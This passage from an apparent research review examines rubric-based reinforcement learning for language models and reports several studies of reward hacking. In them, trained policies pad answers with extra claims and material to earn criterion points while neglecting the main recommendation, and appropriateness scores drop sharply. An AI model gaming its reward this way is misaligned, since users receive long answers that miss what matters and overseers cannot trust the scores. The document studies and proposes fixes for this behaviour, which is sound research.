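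**The judge** affects the size of the drop but not its direction. On the same answers, the appropriateness score fell from 33.7 to 14.4 when GPT-5.6-luna was the judge, and from 78.0 to 69.8 with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge. Doubao-lite and DeepSeek-V4-Pro disagreed more after training. Doubao-lite passed the trained policy's answer while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed it on 44% to 46% of all the physician criteria, compared with 27.5% for the base model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the scores in the table, agrees with physicians nearly as well as they agree with each other (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). The gap is wider on complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

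A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to prevent most of the learning. With a penalty of 0.04, the policy was close to the base model in length, coverage and appropriateness. With a penalty of 0.01, it lost most of the coverage gain and recovered very little appropriateness.

The way the criteria were combined affected how much appropriateness was lost. Under a weighted sum, a policy can miss the main decision and make up the points on easier criteria. The researchers kept the wording of the criteria but grouped them, giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group. This recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the judge read the whole list and give one rating recovered nearly 40%.

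To see why grouping helps, suppose that answers meet each criterion independently and that $p_i$ is the probability of meeting criterion $i$. If its group holds a share $W$ of the total weight, raising $p_i$ increases the expected reward at the rate

$$W\prod_{j\neq i}p_j$$

where the product runs over the other criteria in the group. Take a group of four equally weighted criteria that together hold 40% of the weight. Under a plain sum, meeting the fourth always adds 0.10. Under grouping, it adds only 0.05 on average if the policy meets each of the others half the time, but 0.29 if it meets each of them 90% of the time. The policy therefore gains more by completing a group than by collecting easy points from many.

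ProRubric, the researchers' proposed method, also rewrites each group as a short description and adds conditions that void its credit, such as delaying urgent care. This can make conventional criteria more harmful. In one example, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The group on recognizing an emergency holds 59 of 233 points, and an answer fails it by not telling the user to avoid eating and drinking, so an answer that sends the user straight to an emergency department could still lose all 59 points. It therefore makes sense to remove or rewrite conventional criteria before grouping the rest.

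The two papers differ on the main cause. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* emphasizes what the rubrics leave out, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* emphasizes the weighted sum. The table supports both explanations, since adding one missing criterion recovered 8.2 points and grouping recovered 8.9. Adding that criterion to ProRubric brought appropriateness to 43.1, still 11 points below the base model.

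A model fine-tuned on answers released with RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score, scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the base model. Fine-tuning also beat rubric training on HealthBench, but it lost 5.1 points on GPQA at 4 billion parameters and 12.0 at 8 billion. So answers selected with these rubrics can be good examples to train on, even though reinforcement learning with the same kind of rubrics went wrong.

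The same paper describes a test that requires no training. The researchers edited the base model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points, and adding correct material that no criterion required added 22.7. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, less than the change from a harmless paraphrase. A developer who saw these results could expect the trained model to write long answers that neglect the main point.

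**Writing** was the exception when a judge scored answers from several fields on four general criteria, including whether an answer deals with the main request first and avoids unnecessary material. Average scores fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The writing reward also favored extra material, so that preference alone can't explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the writing policies may work new material into the text instead of tacking it on, but they leave the question open.

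Held-out criteria also come from experts. They can show that a policy has become worse at things those experts value, but they don't measure knowledge the experts lack. A policy that scores no higher on them may still have surpassed those experts in other ways.

### Looking at length, claims and diversity

Length is the easiest property to track. In the medical run with the strong judge, average length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* extracted the factual claims from answers to 200 prompts at eight points in training. As the policy met more presence criteria on a prompt, its answers tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with the number of criteria met (−0.01).

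This makes the lower ratings for factual correctness easier to interpret. The judges' instructions tied those ratings to the number of errors, so a longer answer could score worse even if each statement was as reliable as before. A tester should report the number of incorrect claims, since extra errors can still harm a reader, but also the share of claims that are incorrect, since only a rising share would suggest that the policy's statements had become less reliable.

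A total score can also rise while some qualities get worse. In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) sorted the criteria for a chat policy into five groups, such as factual reliability and communication style. The total score kept rising while the communication style score stagnated and the score on concision criteria fell steadily. Average answer length grew from 3,744 characters at step 400 to 5,180 at step 600.

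Giving the five groups' raw scores equal weight made the policy worse, because groups whose scores varied widely dominated the reward. Xia and colleagues got better results by putting each group's scores on a common scale before averaging them. This raised the average score late in training from 67.4 to 72.5 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark that compares whole answers.

Their results also show that a policy can decline late in training and still score above the base model. With the ordinary rubric reward, the Arena-Hard score rose from the base model's 61.8 to a peak of 70.8, then fell to that average of 67.4.

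Diversity needs a separate test, because a policy can give good answers that are all alike. The ideal KL-penalized policy keeps the base model's relative odds between answers with equal scores, so a loss of variety among full-mark answers is a sign that a run has departed from that ideal. The test is to sample several answers per prompt from the base model and the trained policy, then count the different approaches as well as the different wordings.

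Yang and colleagues saw signs of such a loss. Late in training, their ordinary rubric-trained policies relied on repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. They also measured entropy, which is higher when a policy spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. In science, entropy averaged 0.295 in the ordinary run and 0.347 when training left out randomly chosen criteria. Entropy is only indirect evidence, because a policy can vary its wording while always recommending the same thing.

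*RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared sets of six answers to each of 32 creative-writing prompts. A judge rated how much the answers in each set differed in wording, structure, viewpoint, tone and imagery. The RISE-RL method improved the diversity score by 5.8% relative to the base model, while ordinary rubric training made coherence and style worse. Unlike ordinary rubric training, RISE-RL also generates answers early in training with up to five frequently missed criteria in the prompt, and trains the policy on the best of those answers. So the gain shows that rubric training can be compatible with variety, but not that ordinary rubric training preserves it.

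### What the policies were pulled toward

These results don't fit a simple version of the target reading, in which the policy drifts toward the answer the rubric authors would give. Language models wrote most of these training rubrics, and they were probably stronger than the small policies. Moving toward their usual answers should have improved the policies, as copying high-scoring answers did when it raised appropriateness to 66.3. Instead, the medical policy trained on the weighted sum fell to 26.0. The answer to "My baby has a fever" ran to nearly 11,000 characters, which a physician is unlikely to write. Training seems to pull the policy toward whatever earns points, which need not resemble anything the rubric authors would write.

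Tests with answer keys suggest that the policies mostly kept their knowledge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, went from 69.0% to 68.9%, and the smaller policy's score fell from 65.2% to 62.6%. Hou and colleagues found that ordinary rubric training raised a 14-billion-parameter model's MedQA score from 73.5% to 78.2%. A policy can therefore answer open questions poorly and still do well when asked for one specific fact. If training seems to have removed some knowledge, asking about it directly can help show whether the policy still has it.

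These policies also fell far short of satisfying their rubrics. The medical policy trained with the strong judge still met only 43% of the criteria by weight, so a cap set by the full list of criteria had little chance to take effect. The policies were also small, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. A much larger model might contain more knowledge than the rubric authors have and so have more to lose, or it might satisfy the criteria without padding its answers.

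Physician-written rubrics don't automatically prevent the problem. Fan and Yoon trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench, and the training reward rose while scores from a stronger panel of judges fell. But their training judges were the ones that gave so much credit for content the responses lacked, so the decline is weak evidence about the physicians' criteria.

The target reading's most distinctive prediction concerns cases where the base model is right and a criterion is wrong, such as the faulty base deficit in the acidosis rubric. None of these studies measured how often the policy gave the better answer in such cases before and after training.

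## Finding out what the authors know but did not write down

A rubric written before training can leave out much of what its authors know, because they have to imagine good answers instead of reading them. Methods that draw new criteria from actual answers have beaten fixed rubrics in several experiments. But language models wrote those new criteria, so the gains don't show how much the human experts had left out.

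### Anticipating a good answer and recognizing one

The physician who wrote the acidosis rubric would have had to suspect the figures in the prompt to ask for a check of the base deficit. A physician who reads an answer pointing out the mismatch only has to confirm it, which takes a minute with the blood-gas formulas. The physician knows the same things in both cases, so if a policy learns to repeat the faulty figure, the limit comes from the written rubric and not from the expert's knowledge.

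Recognition also depends on how the answer is written. If an answer used 25 instead of 40 without explaining why, the same physician might think 25 was a mistake and mark the answer down.

Reading answers can also change criteria for worse reasons. In Shankar and colleagues' study of criteria drift, participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one of them said. But two participants who had required every extracted name to be a proper noun decided, after seeing the outputs, that it was enough for most of them to be. They may have been correcting an unreasonable rule or lowering their standard to fit the model.

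In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked experts and ordinary users in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write evaluation criteria, first from a prompt alone and again after reading an output. Five language models did the same. After reading the output, both people and models wrote criteria about features it contained. Experts also wrote criteria in response to its errors, but the models did not. The researchers warn that if models alone write the criteria, the criteria could end up fitted to flawed answers.

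Experts in that study often came up with their factual criteria from the prompt alone, so it seems sensible for rubric authors to write a draft before they see any answers and revise it after reading them. This would combine the opposite policies of ComplexConstraints and RubricBench.

Experts may not need to write the revisions. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a way to learn criteria from experts' comments on a text. The learned rubrics included detailed patterns in the feedback that the initial rubrics lacked. According to a language-model judge, they covered more of the reference criteria but also added unsuitable ones in some fields. Overall agreement with the reference rubrics improved in four of six fields.

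### Lawyers with and without a rubric

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well experts can distinguish better answers from worse ones with and without written criteria. It used 30 tasks from a private set of realistic legal work, such as drafting a client email about a merger. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels, "excellent", "good" and "intermediate". The prompts differed only in the level requested for six qualities, including analytical depth, completeness and judgment.

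Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience then evaluated the answers. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers against an expert-written rubric or chose the better answer in each pair of the three.

| Measure | Pairwise comparison | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual comparisons that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
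| Median time per evaluation | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The rank correlation is 1 when the three levels come out in the intended order, −1 when they come out reversed, and 0 on average when the order is random. The lawyers recovered the intended order almost perfectly without the rubrics and barely at all with them.

The gap between individual judgments is much smaller than the gap between the correlations, mostly because the correlations pool many judgments. Each pair of levels received about 17 pairwise judgments per task. If 17 people are each right 66.9% of the time, independently of one another, their majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time. The correlations therefore reflect the accuracy of a large panel, and a single lawyer choosing between two answers does only moderately better than one with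 a rubric.

The rubrics often failed to separate the answers. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on the same criterion, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. This resembles the earlier example of answers B and C, where one answer is better but both get full marks.

There are several reasons not to read the result as a measure of what experts know but leave unwritten:

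- **Length.** The higher-level answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original comparisons. In a follow-up, 12 of the lawyers judged 300 pairs again after the researchers had replaced the weaker answer with a longer one. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. If length helps and hurts equally, it accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage over chance. Some of the extra text may have been useful analysis, so this isn't purely bias.
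- **Artificial levels.** As Nagl points out, the prompts moved all six qualities together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are good at catching that. Yang and colleagues did try answers with mixed qualities, but only with GPT-5.4 as the grader. Comparison still beat the rubrics, by 58% to 45%.
- **Unvalidated rubrics.** Nagl also notes that nobody had checked these rubrics against graded answers. In a sample of 84 criteria, 80% concerned one of the six qualities, but mostly completeness. A rubric with more on depth or judgment might have done better.
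- **Different people.** Other lawyers had written the rubrics earlier. The study therefore doesn't compare what the same person can write down with what that person can recognize.

The results by experience also suggest that comparison doesn't work by drawing on expertise that lawyers can't put into words. If it did, the most senior lawyers should gain most from it, but comparison beat the rubrics by 5 percentage points among lawyers with at least 20 years' experience and by about 19 points among those with four to seven years. The senior group had only seven members, so the difference may be chance. Choosing between two answers may simply be easier than scoring each one, regardless of the reader's expertise.

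### Adding criteria during training

OnlineRubrics, a method from Rezaei and colleagues, extends a human-written rubric by comparing answers during training. Before each update, it pairs eight of the current policy's answers with eight from an earlier version. The language model o3-mini compares the answers in each pair, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover and turns them into criteria with positive weights. Every new criterion must be based on something in one of the two answers. The method then merges duplicates and adds about eight new criteria to the rubric.

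In the earlier limewater example, the rubric gave credit only for the milky limewater, though one answer also said that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Comparing that answer with one that lacked the remark makes the remark easy to notice, and o3-mini could then write a criterion that rewards it. Rezaei and colleagues use this as their example of a good addition.

However, the remark is wrong, because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A reader who doesn't know this would add a criterion that rewards an error. Comparing answers helps the reader notice a difference, but the reader still has to know which answer is better.

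To test the method, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on expert science and mathematics prompts (the first two columns below) and on general prompts (the other three). The held-out scores are for prompts outside the training set and use only human-written criteria. AlpacaEval is a chat benchmark that measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to a reference answer.

| Training | Held-out expert criteria | GPQA | Held-out general criteria | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
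|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 | 34.7 | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Rubrics by o3-mini, from the prompt alone | 37.1 | 36.6 | 58.8 | 39.5 | 28.2 |
| Human rubrics | 39.2 | 36.2 | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Human rubrics plus criteria from single answers | 40.9 | 33.6 | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| Human rubrics plus criteria from pairs | 41.5 | 38.1 | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

The rubrics o3-mini wrote from the prompt alone were mostly worse than the human ones, but when it could read answers, it found additions that improved on the human rubrics, even when the results were measured by human-written criteria. One would expect this if quality is easier to recognize than to anticipate.

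Comparing answers in pairs contributed less than the method's name suggests. Criteria drawn from single answers gave most of the gain on the held-out criteria, for example 1.7 of the 2.3 points on the expert set. Using pairs made more difference on GPQA and AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval gain over human rubrics was 8.6 points, but only 2.4 after adjusting for length.

The new criteria were also fairly generic. Common themes included reproducibility, practicality and resistance to gaming. For a prompt about synthesizing a chemical from glyoxal, one version of the method added requests for reaction monitoring, a purification strategy and advice on scaling up. These are reasonable, but a careful reader could request them for almost any synthesis. The criteria the paper shows for the other version mostly concern a protein in human neurons, so there is an error, at least in the figure.

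Adding true criteria reduces the unwritten weight in the gradient bound discussed earlier, but it doesn't remove false criteria. OnlineRubrics could separate C from B by rewarding what makes C better, but it can't delete the conventional criterion that D fails, because it leaves the original rubric in place. In the acidosis case, the new criteria might reward checking the base deficit while the old one still required 780 mEq.

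*DR Tulu* uses a similar loop for research reports, but the model writing the criteria can also read the policy's search results, which can bring in knowledge that no rubric author had. Without the new criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower. The model writing the criteria apparently doesn't have to be stronger than the policy. In another run, the policy's own starting model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the criteria and judged the answers, and the average score still rose by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 when GPT-4.1 models did both jobs.

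The way *DR Tulu* selects criteria could work against unusual answers. To limit costs, it keeps the criteria whose scores vary most across the policy's answers. The standard deviation is 0.5 for a criterion that half the answers meet, but 0.24 for one that only one in 16 meets. A criterion that rewards a rare merit is therefore more likely to be dropped.

### Why errors among the best answers matter most

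In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues work out which scoring errors do the most damage. Rank the base model's answers to a prompt by true quality, spread evenly from 0 to 1. Let $q(s)$ be the true quality of the answers with rubric score $s$, and suppose the scores are also spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their Theorem 1 gives the average true quality of the ideal KL-penalized policy as

$$\int_0^1 q(s)\,\omega(s)\,ds,\qquad \omega(s)=\frac{e^{s/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

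This is an average of $q$, weighted by $\omega(s)$ at each score $s$. The exponential in the weight is the same factor that reweights the base model's answers in the earlier formula, so high-scoring answers count more in the average. At $\beta=0.25$, the top tenth of scores has 34% of the weight and the bottom tenth has less than 1%.

The imbalance grows as the penalty weakens. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.01 and the rubric ranks everything correctly except the best tenth, which it puts in reverse order. Average quality falls from 0.99 to 0.91. Reversing the worst tenth instead has no noticeable effect. The theorem also shows that the policy moves equally far from the base model in every case, so the KL divergence cannot reveal the error.

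The theorem assumes that answers get equal scores exactly when they are equal in quality. The four-answer example breaks this assumption both ways, because B and C tie despite differing in quality, while C and D are equally good but score differently. The exact formula therefore doesn't apply to the cases most relevant to a cap. Its main lesson still holds, since the same exponential weights apply to any set of scores.

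The practical advice is to write criteria that separate excellent answers from very good ones. To do this, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a rubric from the prompt and then improve it by comparing answers. When they repeated the improvement step, they used the current rubric in each round to score a pool of answers and showed GPT-4.1 the two best. They took "good" answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their most varied pool held 16 answers per prompt from several strong models.

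They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each kind of rubric. The win rates compare the resulting models with Qwen3-8B, a version that had already received further training. The benchmark columns use expert-written criteria from HealthBench and PRBench-Finance.

| Source of the rubric | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench-Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21.7% | 30.0 | 37.2% | 26.9 |
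| One good pair | 22.4% | 29.1 | 39.1% | 26.9 |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 31.6 | 42.2% | 28.4 |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 33.5 | 48.9% | 29.6 |
| Four great pairs from a varied pool | 34.4% | 35.1 | 49.6% | 30.2 |

Better answers led to better rubrics, and more comparisons helped further. Variety added a little more, especially in health. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early, then declined quickly, while those trained on the most refined rubrics held their gains much longer.

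GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and also judged the comparisons behind the win rates. The researchers used one model for both to keep differences in taste between writer and judge from affecting the results, so the win rates measure how well a rubric captures GPT-4.1's own preferences. This makes them a fairly direct test of whether an author can write down more after seeing good answers. The benchmark gains are smaller but more independent, because they rest on criteria from human experts.

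Even the refined rubrics captured only part of what GPT-4.1 could recognize. On pairs of strong answers, the initial rubrics agreed with its preference 40.3% of the time, and the rubrics from the varied pool 47.9%. Ties counted as errors, so rubrics could score below 50% without being worse than guessing. Still, in about half the pairs, GPT-4.1 preferred one answer and its own rubric did not favor it.

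The method can rewrite existing criteria as well as add new ones, so in principle it could rescue D. In the health data, though, only 5.6% of the changes broadened a criterion to accept several approaches, while 16.7% required an explicit statement or justification. Broadening was also somewhat more common with good pairs than with great ones. The selection step makes a rescue even less likely, because each round shows the writer the two answers that score highest under the current rubric, and an answer that fails a heavily weighted conventional criterion will rarely be one of them. Someone who wants to find such criteria should also show the writer some low-scoring answers that a judge without the rubric rated highly.

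### Whose knowledge the new criteria contain

The gains fit the idea that a fixed rubric can cap a model well below what the rubric's authors could recognize. But the evidence about human authors is indirect, because in OnlineRubrics humans wrote the original criteria and o3-mini wrote the additions. The human authors might have asked for the same additions had they seen the same answers, but the additions may also come from o3-mini's own knowledge of science or from a general sense of what makes an answer clear and practical. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the original authors never revised their rubrics.

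Newer methods don't resolve this. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a model to write finer criteria as the policy improves. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) also trains the policy and the rubric writer together, and notes that rubrics from an off-the-shelf teacher model are limited by that model's ability.

*Chasing the Tail* used GPT-4.1 to write both the initial and the refined rubrics, so the author did not change. The answers GPT-4.1 compared may have been better than any it could have written, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably the stronger model. This is the best evidence here that an author's written criteria can improve when the author sees better work. But the trained policy lost to Qwen3-8B about two-thirds of the time on health prompts, so it was far below any limit set by GPT-4.1's knowledge.

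Comparing answers can also make a cap worse. If a rubric omits the point on which C is better than B, the ideal policy leaves the odds at 5 to 1 against C. Now suppose the authors read both, miss C's advantage, and prefer B, perhaps because it is longer or more familiar. If they add a criterion worth a tenth of the total, which B meets and C fails, the odds against C rise to about 7.5 to 1 at $\beta=0.25$ and to about 110,000 to 1 at $\beta=0.01$.

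A rubric that keeps changing also makes progress harder to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that an apparent improvement may come from a changed standard instead of a better model. Rezaei and colleagues avoid this by scoring every policy on the same held-out human criteria.

When experts can't recognize quality by reading, as with AlphaGo's Move 37, reading more won't help, but seeing the results can. For example, if patients' later blood tests showed that an unusual treatment had worked, experts could write criteria for an approach they would otherwise have rejected.

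## Designing an experiment that separates the two readings

The studies described so far compare training methods, judges or rubrics. To test whether rubric training pulls a policy back toward the rubric authors' own answers, an experiment has to measure a result that would differ between the two readings.

| What to observe | Necessary-condition reading | Target reading |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers that fail a criterion | Become rarer | Become rarer |
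| Conventional and unconventional answers with equal scores | Keep the proportions they had in the base model | Shift toward the conventional ones |
| Policies trained on necessary criteria from authors of different skill | End up about equally good | Are better when the authors are better |
| The policy's answers against the authors' own, on an outside measure | Can be better | Are about equal at best |

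The loss of good answers that fail a criterion is the easiest of these to observe, but it doesn't separate the two readings. Any reward that takes points from an answer makes it rarer, and a defender of the necessary-condition reading can reply that the criterion wasn't necessary. A study that finds only this loss shows that a criterion was bad, but not whether good criteria impose a cap.

### Rubrics from authors of graded skill

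In medicine, students, residents and specialists could each write rubrics for the same prompts. The experimenter would train the same base model separately on each set, with the same judge, KL penalty and number of steps. The rubric writers would also answer the prompts themselves, and outside raters would score both their answers and the trained policies' answers. The results support the target reading if the policies' scores rise point for point with the writers' scores, and the necessary-condition reading if the policies' scores hardly change.

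Comparing the rubrics as written would mix up medical knowledge with rubric-writing skill, because less experienced authors probably write more conventional criteria. Each group therefore needs a second arm, in which an outside expert uses the checks described earlier to remove or loosen the conventional criteria. The expert adds no criteria, because that would put expert knowledge into the students' rubrics. The prediction in the table applies only to these cleaned rubrics.

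Specialists will still think of more necessary conditions than students, which should help under either reading. The experimenter can reduce this problem by matching the cleaned rubrics on the number of criteria and on how many of the base model's answers get full marks. The match won't be perfect, so a small advantage for the specialists' rubrics would be weak evidence. An advantage as large as the gap between the groups' own answers would be much stronger evidence.

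All groups should also write their rubrics in the same way. *Writer-R1* (2026) compares two methods of writing rubrics for creative and practical writing, with matched training procedures and budgets. Models trained with the better method scored 0.097 points higher, about twice the gain from reinforcement learning under either method. If specialists drafted their rubrics from sample answers and students drafted theirs from the prompt alone, a difference caused by the method could be mistaken for an effect of expertise.

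*RubricArmor* (2026) comes close to this design, except that language models write the rubrics. It reports training three small policies on rubrics from different generators for the same 2,000 user queries. Every generator's rubrics improved the policies, and those from the paper's own generator did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. This shows that the choice of rubric author can matter. But the generators differ in how well they write rubrics as well as in what they know, and the experiment had no arm with only necessary criteria.

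### Planting an outdated convention

Expert advice sometimes turns out to be wrong, and a base model trained on recent text will usually have learned the correction. In 2000, the American Academy of Pediatrics advised that children at high risk of allergy not eat peanuts until age three. In 2015, the LEAP trial found that eating peanuts early greatly reduced the risk of peanut allergy. An experimenter could collect several dozen such reversals, write prompts about each, and add the old advice to some of the rubrics.

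The wording of the planted criterion decides what the experiment can show. There are two useful versions:

- **Strict:** "Advises waiting until age three." A correct answer has to fail this. Both readings predict that correct answers will become rarer, so this version only checks that the policy responds to the planted criterion.
- **Loose:** "Mentions the advice to wait until age three." An answer that repeats the old advice meets this, but so does an answer that explains why doctors dropped it. The target reading predicts that the share of answers endorsing the old advice will grow, while the necessary-condition reading predicts no change in the balance between the two.

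A third arm should add a harmless criterion of the same weight, such as a warning that whole peanuts are a choking hazard, to help separate the effect of the old advice from the effect of a longer rubric. Planting half of the conventions in one run and the other half in a second run would also help, because each convention would then appear with and without its planted criterion.

The experimenter should also vary the weight of the planted criterion, because even a modest weight can have a large effect when the KL penalty is weak. Aich and colleagues' work on diagnosing rubrics provides a model for this. They damaged 25%, 50% or 75% of the criteria in clean expert rubrics and used each clean rubric as the control for its damaged versions. Expert weights aren't always a safe starting point, because they found that the weights in 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics were inverted, with more points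 for criteria that a simulated panel considered less essential.

After training, the experimenter should also ask the policy short, direct questions, such as "At what age can a baby with eczema first eat peanut?" A policy that answers these correctly but repeats the old advice in long answers still has the knowledge but has learned not to use it there. The experimenter should also check the conventions that were never planted. If the policy becomes more old-fashioned about those too, no single criterion is responsible, and cleaning the rubrics may not fix the problem.

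### Comparing equal-scoring answers before and after training

The ideal KL-penalized policy preserves the base model's odds between answers with equal scores, so a change in those odds is direct evidence that something other than the score influenced the policy. To measure this change, the experimenter samples many answers from the base model and the trained policy and keeps only those with full marks. Experts who don't know which model wrote each answer then judge whether it is good and whether it is conventional.

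The experimenter has to define "conventional" before training. About ten rubric authors could answer each prompt, and the experimenter would list the approaches they take. Any good answer that takes none of those approaches counts as unconventional. The two kinds of answer also need equal average scores from the training judge, so the judge has to grade each answer several times.

A shift toward conventional answers still wouldn't prove that the rubric authors' habits caused it. Without a KL penalty, training favors whichever full-mark answer the model already gives more often. That is usually the conventional one, so this effect would produce the same shift.

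The experiment needs prompts on which the base model's most common good answer differs from the one the rubric authors would give. On these prompts, the authors' rarer answer should become more common if training pulls the policy toward the authors, and rarer still if training only amplifies what is already common. A control run that randomly shuffles the scores among the answers to each prompt would show how much the mix of answers drifts when the reward carries no information.

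### Judging authors and policy by outcomes

The most direct test compares the policy with its rubric authors on outcomes that played no part in the rubric. Forecasting suits this well. Suppose the model must write a short analysis of whether a drug trial will reach its main goal, ending in a probability. Experienced analysts write criteria about the reasoning, such as starting from the success rate of similar trials and accounting for the trial's size. They also submit their own forecasts for a separate set of test questions.

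Once the trial results are in, the experimenter gives each forecast a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Lower scores are better. If a trial succeeds, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16. The experts can't build the outcomes into the rubric because they write it before anyone knows them.

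The comparison needs four models: the base model, the rubric-trained policy, a clone of the analysts' forecasts and a policy trained directly on the outcomes of past trials. The last of these shows whether the base model had room to improve. The possible results mean different things:

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The base model is worse than the analysts, and the rubric-trained policy is better | The analysts' own level is not a cap |
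| The base model is better than the analysts, and rubric training moves it back toward their level | The target reading is right for these rubrics |
| The outcome-trained policy beats the analysts, but the rubric-trained policy only matches them | Something about rubric training holds the policy back |
| Every model is worse than the analysts | Nothing about a cap |

In many fields, outcomes don't arrive that quickly, so researchers have to rely on judges. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) uses two judges from different model families and gives both a reference answer but not the rubric. This is reasonable for checking reward hacking, but in a test for a cap, the judges could penalize a policy for departing from the reference even where the policy is right.

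### How many answers the test needs

Suppose that unconventional good answers make up 15% of the base model's answers and that the experimenter wants to detect a fall to 10%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size (the power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level). With $p_1=0.15$ and $p_2=0.10$, the number of independent answers needed from each model is

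$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times 0.2175}{0.0025}\approx 680$$

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power.

Taking 16 answers to each of 43 prompts gives 688 answers, but answers to the same prompt are not independent. If the model has learned that introducing peanut early is safer, this will probably appear in many of its 16 answers, and if it hasn't, it will appear in none. A second answer to a prompt therefore adds much less information than an answer to a new prompt.

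With $m$ answers per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required number of answers grows by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

At a correlation of 0.5, the factor for 16 answers is 8.5. The 688 answers are equivalent to about 81 independent ones, and the standard error of the difference is about 5 percentage points, as large as the effect itself. A proper test would need about 5,800 answers to about 360 prompts. Sampling more answers per prompt would barely reduce the number of prompts, because the test would still need at least about 340.

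Testing both models on the same prompts reduces these numbers somewhat, since a hard prompt is hard for both. The equal-score comparison needs more answers because it uses only those with full marks. If 30% of answers get full marks, collecting 680 usable ones requires about 2,300 in total, even before correcting for repeated prompts.

All the answers from one trained policy also reflect the same chance effects of its training run, so even 10,000 of them describe only one run. Attributing a difference to the rubric therefore requires several runs per arm, with different random seeds.

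### Partial evidence on author skill

Gunjal and colleagues come closest to the graded-author design, because they varied who wrote the rubrics in their HealthBench runs.

| Rubric writer | Score |
|---|---|
| o3-mini, with reference answers | 35.9% |
| Human experts | 34.8% |
| GPT-4o | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | 32.7% |
| o3-mini, without reference answers | 32.0% and 32.4% in two comparisons |
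| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 31.9% |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 31.1% |

The scores only loosely follow the ability of the model that wrote the rubrics. Rubrics from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well as those o3-mini wrote without reference answers, and better than those from a Qwen model more than four times the size. Giving o3-mini reference answers raised its result by nearly 4 points, so knowledge in the rubric seems to matter. Both readings can explain this gain, because a reference answer can supply necessary conditions as well as conventions.

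Most of the gaps are also small compared with the effect of other choices. When Gunjal and colleagues varied the rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers, the score ranged from 34.9% with only the essential criteria to 38.8% without the importance labels. The full rubrics scored 37.2% in that comparison but 35.9% in the table, although the setup appears to be much the same. That 1.3-point difference is larger than the 1.1-point gap between o3-mini's best rubrics and the human ones.

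The test also uses physician-written criteria, which should favor policies trained on human rubrics and reward broad coverage. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and, according to the paper, also scored the main results, so a policy that had learned to exploit that judge could have kept its advantage in the test. Without a score for the experts' own answers, the comparison can't show whether any policy reached their level.

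Other comparisons of human-written and model-written rubrics have had mixed results. Rezaei and colleagues found human rubrics better than o3-mini's on 7 of 9 measures. In *Compute as Teacher* (2025), a model synthesizes its own stand-in for a reference answer, then writes a rubric from it. For two of three models, training on these rubrics worked about as well as training on physicians' rubrics. Mehta and colleagues compare their expert rubrics with synthetic ones from another project, but describe the result as suggestive because the base models and training methods differed.

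In *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B reads a medical article, writes a question about it, answers the question up to 32 times, writes a rubric with the article in view and grades its own answers. It is then trained to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. Its score on 500 HealthBench prompts rose from 26.7% to 29.6%. When the researchers used the stronger GPT-4o-mini to write the rubrics and grade the answers, the result was not significantly better.

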